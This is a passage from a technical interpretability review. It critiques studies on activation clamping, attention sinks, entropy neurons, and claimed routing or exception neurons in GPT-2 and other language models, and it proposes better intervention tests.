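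That experiment is about training, but a clamp can mislead in the same way. The fairest control for a large channel is therefore another channel that is naturally large. LLaMA-3.2-1B may not have one at this point, since every other channel of the first token in the paper's example is below 2 in magnitude. Channel numbers also don't carry over between models. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between the versions' three largest channels.

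### Ordinary words that become sinks without a clamp

Some text puts ordinary words into the first-token mode without any intervention. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2 the same word hundreds of times in a row. As the run grew longer, the repeated words' norms approached the first token's, and the words drew attention comparable to the first token's in the middle layers.

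The cause is in the first attention layer, which normally marks the first token as different. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so attention returns its own value vector. A token at the end of a long run of one repeated word attends mostly to copies of itself, and averaging their identical value vectors gives nearly the same result. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the last token's representation converges to that of the same word on its own. A few MLP neurons then respond to it as they would to a first token. Zeroing those neurons reduced the norms of both the first token and the repeated words.

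So later layers can treat an ordinary word as a sink, even far from the start of the text. These runs also provide naturally occurring activation values to use in a clamp. They don't show that the neurons are sufficient, because a repeated word's entire state resembles the first token's. Clamping the same neurons on a word that isn't repeated would test their effect without the rest of that state.

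The mode may also vary in degree. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found tokens in several models, mostly from the Qwen family, that behave normally at first and become weaker sinks in the middle layers. In one 14-billion-parameter model, an MLP in layer 22 converts these tokens by writing a vector to them. Tokens that receive a larger vector draw more attention and remain sinks for longer, with durations ranging from 2 to 22 layers. A researcher who clamps an activation at a range of values in such a model should expect the sink's strength to change gradually, and should report that strength as well as whether a sink formed.

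### How large a dose is

Clamp values for different neurons aren't comparable as they stand. Raising one neuron's activation by 10 may barely disturb the residual stream, while raising another's by 10 may swamp it. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measures the dose relative to the stream. (This is Hongliang Liu, not the Liu who studied rare tokens.) If $r$ is the stream's vector at the neuron's layer and $v$ is the neuron's output vector, the budget is

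$$B = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Raising the activation by $t$ adds $t\,v$ to the stream, and when $t = B$ the addition is as long as the stream itself. The dose is $g = t/B$. Liu found that $v$ is usually almost perpendicular to $r$. The old vector and the addition then form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the new vector and $v$ is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

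Alignment matters more than length because later layers normalize the stream. In six models, the measured alignment matched this formula to within about 0.02.

The next table uses a hypothetical stream of length 50 and an output vector of length 2, so $B = 25$. The last column shows how a real neuron, neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, behaves at the same alignment on prompts such as "a + b =" with numbers filled in.

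| Added activation $t$ | Dose $g$ | Alignment | Effect of the real neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The model still adds |
| 7.8 | 0.31 | 0.30 | The model starts to multiply |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.71 | The model multiplies |
| 38.7 | 1.55 | 0.84 | The output collapses |

The useful range lies between doses of 0.1 and 2, and a researcher has to sweep across doses to find it. Someone who tried only a dose of 2 would have seen broken output and might have called the neuron destructive, while trying only 0.1 would have made it look irrelevant.

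Clamping random neurons makes the text collapse at similar doses. Liu clamped 24 of them in each model and raised the dose until the text became highly repetitive. This happened at an average dose of 1.46 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.37 in Qwen3-4B, and only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Almost all of the length of Gemma's residual stream lies along one dimension, so a much smaller addition can overwhelm the other dimensions. A dose that is moderate for one model family can therefore cause collapse in another.

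Some architectures also limit what a clamp can do. Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which shrinks the combined output back to a fixed size however high the researcher sets one neuron. In Liu's tests, clamps of up to 80 in either direction never brought the alignment above 0.19. Researchers can avoid this limit by adding the neuron's vector directly to the stream, but the neuron could not make that change by itself.

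### Two neurons that change the response

Liu's controls for the arithmetic neuron are convincing. Ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, never produced multiplication at any dose, and the model went on adding correctly. Clamping the arithmetic neuron also overrode worked examples of addition placed in the prompt. A screen based on small changes would have missed it. When Liu ranked 61 neurons by the gradient of the model's preference for multiplication, which estimates the effect of a tiny clamp, this neuron came last.

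Clamping the second neuron, number 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, made the model answer English prompts in Chinese, even when the prompt asked for an answer only in English. The change began at an alignment of about 0.32 and the output collapsed near 0.84, similar to the doses for the arithmetic neuron. Clamping ten matched random neurons left the text in fluent English.

The two neurons act on different timescales. Well above its threshold, the language neuron changes the first word of the answer. The arithmetic neuron changes nothing in the first six generated tokens at any dose, and the product first appears at the eighth token. A researcher who measured only the next token would have found the language neuron and dismissed the arithmetic neuron. Near its threshold, the language neuron is also slow, and Chinese can take up to 96 tokens to appear. Given enough tokens, it responds to alignments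 as low as 0.20. Reports of a threshold should therefore state the response length.

### Why a flipped response is weaker evidence than a rerouted token

These experiments show that one neuron can control a response. They are weaker evidence that the model routes tokens through that neuron, partly because a generated response feeds back into the model. Once the first few words are in Chinese, the model may process every later token differently just because it is continuing a Chinese text. After the clamped language neuron had switched the answer to Chinese, Liu released the clamp, and the answer stayed in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases. But when Liu supplied a Chinese opening and never touched the neuron, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, so the persistence came from the text. By contrast, multiplication mostly reverted to addition after Liu released the clamp.

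Running the clamped model on fixed text removes this feedback, because the model's predictions no longer affect the words it reads. The researcher can then clamp one token at a time and look at the heads and neurons that act on it. To show that the language neuron switches a processing mode, a researcher would have to find components that behave differently on Chinese and English text, and show that the clamp shifts them from the English pattern to the Chinese one.

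The size of the clamp is another reason for caution. Before clamping, nearly all the neurons Liu studied had an alignment close to zero on generic text, so an alignment of 0.3 is far above what they ordinarily contribute. The arithmetic neuron's threshold is within its natural range only if the neuron comes near that level without a clamp, for instance on real multiplication problems. Zeroing the neuron on those problems would test whether the model needs it to multiply, and the answer could easily be no, as with the gating channel. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that the effect of copying in a donor's activation depends on the contrast between donor and recipient, while the effect of ablation depends on what the component contributes to the current input, and that neither sets a limit on the other.

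A simple measure of the response can also indicate success after the model has stopped working. Clamping the language neuron at the highest values still makes the model write Chinese, but the text becomes repetitive. Counting Chinese characters would score that output as a complete switch.

What a clamp can show depends on its layer. Liu clamped two neurons in the last tenth of the layers in Qwen models, expecting them to steer the output, but neither had any effect at a dose that left the text coherent. Liu attributes this to having too few layers left to act on the change. A null result there is weak evidence against routing, because the same signal might start a mode if it arrived in an earlier layer. A positive result is also ambiguous. A neuron in the last MLP has no later component to switch, but it can still change the response by directly raising the scores of Chinese words.

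## Is the exception neuron in GPT-2 a switch or an indicator?

Neuron 2123 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small is an indicator. It can't switch that layer between processing modes, because the layer computes all its neurons in parallel and none receives another's output. This conclusion follows from the architecture, and the clamping experiment that seems to support it could not have detected a switch. The evidence that the layer has distinct modes at all is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

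### Seven consensus neurons and one exception neuron

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the best linear map from the last MLP's input to its output. He scored each token by how far the MLP's output differed from the map's prediction, then compared the 25% of tokens with the smallest differences (near-linear) with the 5% with the largest (most nonlinear). He counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above 0.1. Neuron 2123, which he calls the exception handler, fired on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons, which he calls the consensus neurons, each fired on 75% to 99% of the near-linear tokens but only 16% to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. The number of consensus neurons that fire on a token is the token's consensus level.

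| Consensus level | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Average length of the MLP's output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The values change gradually from the top row to the bottom row, although those two rows alone look like two modes. Only about a fifth of neuron 2123's firings occur at level 0.

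Balogh also reports that neuron 2123 is 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each consensus neuron, and compares this to an if/else rule. The score is calculated by taking the tokens on which at least one of the two neurons fires and finding the share on which only one does. For neuron 2, one of the consensus neurons, the score is 95.7%. But neuron 2 fires on 78.3% of all tokens and neuron 2123 on 11.3%, so the score would be 89% even if they fired independently. Neuron 2 also fires on about a third of the tokens where neuron 2123 does, whereas two neurons following an if/else rule would never fire together.

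Some of the opposition comes from selection, because Balogh chose all eight neurons for behaving differently on the same two groups of tokens. He compared them with 1,000 random sets of neurons with broadly similar firing rates. The exception neuron's firing rate varied across consensus levels by at most 53.5 percentage points in these sets, compared with 94.3 points in the original set. An untrained GPT-2 showed no gradient across consensus levels. The pattern is therefore learned and unusually strong, though a fairer control would use neurons whose firing shifts nearly as much between the two groups.

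The evidence that the pattern is binary is also weak. Balogh used eight neurons from the layer, only one of them a consensus neuron, to predict whether a token was among the 25% that the layer processes least linearly. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. Knowing only whether each neuron fired gave 79.2% accuracy, and knowing the exact activations gave 78.8%. Balogh concludes that treating the neurons as on or off loses essentially nothing, but both versions were only about four percentage points better than always answering "no", so there was little accuracy to lose.

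### Why the clamp could not have rerouted anything

Zeroing neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, and clamping it on for consensus tokens had no measurable effect. Balogh compares the neuron to a vote-counting display, which can be removed without changing the election.

The comparison is apt, but the experiment doesn't support it. Let $h$ be the residual stream just before the last MLP. The model's final state is

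$$z = h + b + \sum_j a_j(h)\,v_j$$

where $b$ is the layer's constant vector, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are neuron $j$'s activation and output vector. Each activation depends on $h$ and on nothing else. Clamping neuron 2123 at $c$ therefore changes the final state to

$$z + (c - a_{2123})\,v_{2123}$$

and leaves the other 3,071 activations exactly as they were. Only the final normalization and the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final state into logits, come afterwards. There is no later head or neuron whose mode could change.

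The null result shows only that this neuron's own contribution has little effect on average loss. A 5% rise in perplexity under the clamp would have shown a larger contribution, but it still would not have shown whether the neuron is a switch. Several other neurons fire on nearly the same tokens, so redundancy could also be hiding this neuron's contribution.

Zeroing the neuron does almost nothing on tokens where it is already off, and at consensus level 7, it is off on 99.5% of tokens. Only the results at low consensus levels therefore test whether the model needs the neuron. Balogh also doesn't report what activation value he used when he clamped the neuron on. An activation of 0.11 would count as firing, but in the follow-up paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), the neuron's high activations cluster above 1.5. Without the value, readers can't tell whether the clamp matched the neuron's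 activation on real exception tokens.

### What neuron 2123 contributes

Neuron 2123 does have a known effect on predictions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had already identified it as an entropy neuron, a neuron that changes how confident the model is without much changing which token it prefers. (The entropy of a prediction is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.)

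An entropy neuron has a long output vector that points in a direction the unembedding almost ignores. Let $W_U$ be the unembedding, and let $z$ now be the final state without the neuron's contribution $a\,v$. If $W_U v \approx 0$, then after normalization, and leaving out constants, the logits are

$$\frac{W_U(z + a\,v)}{\lVert z + a\,v\rVert} \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert z + a\,v\rVert}\cdot\frac{W_U z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

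The neuron multiplies every logit by the same factor. If its contribution is half as long as $z$ and perpendicular to it, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. A token that led its only rival by 3.0 logits then leads by 2.68, and its probability falls from 95.3% to 93.6%. A contribution that points against $z$ can instead shorten the final state and make the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a pair of neurons with these opposite effects in a replication of GPT-2 Small.

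Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean, once normally and once with the normalization's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed most of the ablation's effect for entropy neurons, about 80% in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the same path by replacing normalization in GPT-2 Medium with a fixed linear scaling and fine-tuning the model. Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, so the missing normalization may not account for the whole difference.

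Perplexity is a poor measure of what such a neuron does. Lower confidence raises loss when the model's top prediction is right and reduces it when that prediction is wrong, so the two effects can cancel. Stolfo and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in loss and also measured entropy directly. In one experiment, they repeated a 100-token passage and prevented individual neurons from rising above their average activation during the first pass. This cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% for neuron 2378, another entropy neuron in the layer, and raised it slightly for neuron 2123. Neuron 2123 had a small effect in this experiment, so "not causal" is too strong if it means that the neuron has no effect.

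*Darkness Visible* groups neuron 2123 with four others that fire on at least 90% of the same exception tokens, and calls the five neurons the Core. Balogh reports that their output vectors push towards words such as "the", "in" and "and", and describes this as a reset of the vocabulary. The entropy account casts doubt on this interpretation too. Any vector favours some tokens most, even if it barely changes their logits, and two of the five, neurons 2123 and 2910, are entropy neurons whose output lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This probably explains much of why the Core supplies 54% of the layer's output length on exception tokens but has so little effect on perplexity.

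### Does the layer matter more when consensus fails?

The main causal evidence for routing comes from removing the whole MLP. Balogh set the MLP's output to zero and found that perplexity rose from 5.4 to 7.7 at level 0 and from 39.5 to 43.5 at level 7. The last layer suits this comparison because its output at one token affects only the prediction at that token.

The size of the difference depends on the units. In percentages, the effect is 4.3 times as large at level 0 as at level 7. In nats, the rises are 0.360 and 0.096, a ratio of about 3.7. In raw perplexity points, which depend on the baseline, the rise is smaller at level 0 (2.3) than at level 7 (4.0).

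A larger problem is that Balogh's ablation removed more at level 0 than at level 7, because the MLP's average output is 2.8 times as long at level 0. The next table shows the rise in loss divided by the length of the removed output, and separately by the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the MLP.

| Consensus level | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise per 100 units of output length | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in loss per nat of KL divergence |
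|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.19 | 0.414 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.22 | 0.315 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.238 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.137 | 0.18 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.096 | 0.14 | 0.212 | 0.45 |

Relative to its length, the MLP's output is about as useful at level 6 as at level 0. Most of the difference in usefulness between levels therefore tracks the size of the output, which is consistent with a layer that does more of the same thing on some tokens. But length overstates the size of the intervention at level 0, because some of it comes from entropy neurons. Relative to the KL divergence, which measures the change in the model's predictions, the MLP's output is still about twice as useful at level 0 as at level 7.

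Baseline difficulty doesn't explain this remaining difference. A fixed change in logits usually raises the loss less on predictable tokens, and the tokens that follow level 0 tokens are much more predictable. That should make the effect at level 0 look smaller, so it counts in Balogh's favour. The MLP is probably more useful when consensus fails, but by a factor nearer two than four after adjusting for how much it changes the predictions.

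Deleting the layer is also the wrong test of Balogh's claim that consensus tokens get nearly linear processing and exception tokens get a nonlinear correction, because it removes the MLP's linear part, nonlinear part and constant vector together. Replacing the MLP with its best linear approximation would remove only the nonlinearity. Balogh did this in a companion paper, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), but in other models and without sorting tokens by consensus. In GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised perplexity by 12.3% in the last layer and by only 1.6% in the least affected layer. If the same replacement in GPT-2 Small did far more harm at consensus level 0 than at level 7, that would support the routing claim much more directly.

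### Averages that cancel

When Balogh zeroed the five Core neurons together, perplexity rose by 2.4% on tokens at low consensus and fell by 0.4% on tokens at high consensus. Across all tokens it rose by only 0.2%, which on its own would suggest that the layer hardly needs these neurons. The overall rise is small partly because most tokens are at high consensus, and partly because the two effects have opposite signs. The two figures average to 0.2% if about one token in five is at low consensus.

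The subgroups show opposite effects, which partly cancel when the data are pooled. Balogh calls this Simpson's paradox, but in that paradox every subgroup shows the same trend and the pooled data show the reverse.

Zeroing larger groups of neurons reveals more. Besides the Core, Balogh identified ten neurons that mainly suppress wrong candidates and five that respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

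| Neurons set to zero | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Core (5) | +0.2% |
| Neurons that suppress wrong candidates (10) | +1.3% |
| Boundary neurons (5) | −0.3% |
| All 20 | +2.1% |

The separate effects add up to 1.2%, but zeroing all 20 neurons together has an effect of 2.1%. The neurons can't affect one another, so the extra damage must arise in the final normalization or in the conversion of logits into probabilities. Testing the neurons one at a time or in separate groups therefore understates their combined effect.

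### Lower probability but better perplexity

Balogh found that at full consensus, the last MLP lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.020, and he concludes that the layer does harm there. He suggests skipping it for tokens at full consensus, roughly 40% of all tokens, to save computation and improve predictions. In the first paper, however, removing the MLP at full consensus raised perplexity by 10.1%.

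Both results can be true, because perplexity penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than average probability does. Suppose a model makes two predictions.

| | Probability of the correct token, first prediction | Second prediction | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the MLP | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 10.5 |
| With the MLP | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.415 | 6.5 |

The MLP lowers the correct token's probability by 0.10 in a prediction that was good and raises it by only 0.02 in one that was poor. The average probability falls, but perplexity improves greatly because the second probability triples.

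Other work suggests that GPT-2's last layer hedges in this way. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the final layer of GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models lowers the scores of correct answers to factual prompts. The last MLP contributes by pushing the final state towards an "average" token, which they interpret as protection against large losses from overconfidence. Stolfo and colleagues saw the same trade-off in neuron 2378, which slightly raises loss on correct predictions but prevents large losses on confident mistakes.

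Hedging may also explain a result that Balogh cites as evidence of routing. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used a gradient-based method to rank the layer's neurons by their estimated contribution to the answer, then zeroed the top 20. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. He takes this to mean that the neurons route information instead of storing facts. The result counts against storage, but removing a hedge would also raise the probability of answers that the model already favours.

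Skipping the layer therefore looks like a bad idea. If skipping it raises perplexity by 10.1% on 40% of tokens, overall perplexity rises by about 3.9%. This would save 40% of the computation in one of twelve MLPs, or about 3% of the model's MLP computation. The accuracy results don't support skipping either, since at full consensus the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, a net gain of 5.3 percentage points. Balogh leaves the question of how much skipping raises perplexity to future work, though his first paper had already measured something close to it.

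### Conflicting definitions of firing

The two papers report different firing rates for neuron 2123, even though both use GPT-2 Small and about 500,000 tokens from the same Wikipedia dataset.

| Threshold | *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |

At the lower threshold, the first paper counts the neuron as firing when its activation is above 0.1, while *Darkness Visible* uses the activation's absolute value. GELU returns values between −0.1 and −0.17 for inputs from about −1.5 to −0.25, so the second definition also counts some slightly negative activations as firing.

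Taking absolute values can't explain the whole discrepancy. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so absolute values make no difference at a threshold of 1.0, where the rates are still 6.2% and 11.3%. Balogh's *Darkness Visible* also describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3. These would count as firing at a threshold of 0.1 with or without absolute values, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 11.3% at that threshold.

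The consensus levels don't match either. Level 0 contains 2.3% of tokens in the first paper but 206 of 204,800, or 0.1%, in the second. The first paper describes these tokens as function words such as "a" and "the", while the second describes them as largely paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and places function words at level 7. The probabilities also show that the groups differ. In the second paper, the model's favourite token at level 0 has an average probability of 0.057 before the MLP acts. In the first, perplexity without the MLP is 7.7, so the correct token, and therefore the favourite, must have an average probability of at least 1/7.7, or 0.13.

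Readers therefore can't safely combine the papers' results by consensus level, and how much skipping the layer hurts performance is known only roughly. Publishing the full distribution of each neuron's activations, with one definition of firing, would resolve much of the confusion.

### Token identity or context

If the model routes tokens to nonlinear processing, the route could depend on the token itself or on its context. Balogh tested this in GPT-2 Medium by measuring how much each prediction worsened when he replaced an MLP with its linear approximation. He then trained simple classifiers to predict which tokens would have worse predictions, using the token's embedding, the rest of the MLP's input (which he calls context), or both. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

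| Layer | Token only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.538 | 0.536 |
| 12 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| 23 (last) | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.609 |

Balogh concludes that context determines how a token is routed and that token identity adds essentially nothing. In the last layer, context predicts routing better than token identity, but not by much, and none of the classifiers predicts well. A classifier given only the token's type scored 0.607 in that layer, slightly more than context alone. The "context" input may also contain information about the token's identity, because earlier layers compute it partly from that token.

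Transfer between texts is better evidence. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear MLP in layer 12, based on the average increase in error over at least ten occurrences when a linear version replaced it. In other Wikipedia articles, he could measure 149 of them again, and only 47 still qualified. For 40, the linear version now did better. The correlation between the old and new increases was 0.041, and on fiction it was −0.062. A regression on 13 features, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the increase.

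These results make a fixed list of "nonlinear" tokens implausible, but noise could explain part of the list's failure to hold up on new text. In layer 12, the median effect was 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile was 0.45, so a single occurrence can dominate an average over ten. The list also contains only tokens with high averages, and many of those averages would fall on new text by chance alone. Splitting one set of articles in half and correlating the token averages from the two halves would show how high the correlation could have been.

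For GPT-2 Small, this suggests defining classes by a token's context as well as its identity. "Commas" may be too broad a class if the layer processes a comma differently in a list than at the end of a clause. The evidence is indirect because the companion paper didn't test GPT-2 Small.

### A weak test in larger models

Balogh reports that the pattern doesn't replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but he looked for it in the wrong neurons. He chose neurons in the larger models by reusing the numbers of neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons from GPT-2 Small. As he acknowledges in an appendix, neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models. In GPT-2 Medium, he also examined layer 11, which is in the middle of that model's 24 layers.

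Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium fired on about 2% of tokens at every level that occurred. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, its firing rate rose from 1.6% when none of the seven neurons fired to 10.1% when three did, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 Small. One would expect these results from eight arbitrary neurons. They don't show that larger models lack the structure, so they don't support Balogh's suggestion that sharp routing appears only when a layer is too narrow for smoother alternatives.

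A proper test would repeat the original selection in each model's last layer, because Balogh later predicted that deeper models would have an equivalent structure there. Part of this search is easy because Stolfo and colleagues used output vectors to identify entropy neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium and models from four other families. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* ablated three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144. It is unknown whether any of the entropy neurons has a matching group of consensus neurons.

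### Interventions that would decide the matter

Which neurons fire in the last MLP depends only on its input, so a test for a switch has to change that input. Replacing the whole input with another token's would be uninformative, because the MLP would then produce that token's output. A better test changes one upstream contribution at a time, and only in the copy of the residual stream that enters the MLP, leaving the copy that bypasses it unchanged. If changing a single direction moved a token from level 7 to level 0, turned neuron 2123 on and made the layer's output strongly nonlinear, that direction would be a good candidate for the switch. Varying its strength would show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

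Stolfo and colleagues forced an attention head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token while the model read repeated text. Neuron 2123's activation fell substantially, while doing the same to comparison heads had little effect. Something the head detects therefore helps turn the neuron on, at least in repeated text. This comes close to testing whether the neuron is a switch, but the experiment did not measure whether the consensus neurons and the rest of the layer change with it.

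Clamping the neurons as a group would instead measure how much of the layer's effect they supply together. Neuron 2123's output vector points in nearly the same direction as the average of the seven consensus neurons' vectors (cosine similarity 0.838), and on natural exception tokens it largely replaces them. Turning it on while they stay on adds a similar vector twice, which rarely happens in ordinary text. A better test would clamp neuron 2123 on and the seven consensus neurons off, using values from a real exception token, and record entropy as well as loss. Even then, the layer's other 3,064 neurons would not respond to the change.

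To compare consensus levels fairly, a researcher could remove the same amount of MLP output at each. Removing 36% of the output at level 0 would remove as much, measured by average length, as removing all of it at level 7. If the damage is proportional to the amount removed, loss should rise by about 0.13 nats at level 0, compared with 0.096 at level 7. Because length includes directions that the unembedding discards, a second version of the test should match the change in logits.

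Swapping MLP outputs between the two classes of token would show whether the outputs differ in content or only in size. The researcher would replace the MLP's output on a level-7 token with the output from a level-0 token, rescaled to the original output's length, and then do the reverse. Swaps between tokens of the same level would measure the harm from mismatched text. If swaps across levels did much more damage in both directions, the layer would be doing something different for the two groups. If both kinds of swap did equal damage, it would be better to describe the layer as making larger corrections on some tokens.

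Researchers can test whether a single neuron acts as a switch only in a layer that has others after it. Balogh also lists exception neurons in layers 7 to 10, including neuron 1990 in layer 7, which almost never fires together with that layer's one consensus neuron. Four more layers follow, so if neuron 1990 is a switch, clamping it could reveal this by changing the mode of later heads and neurons. It is a less promising candidate than neuron 2123 seemed to be, because *Darkness Visible* found no group of neurons before the last layer that fire together as consistently as the Core.
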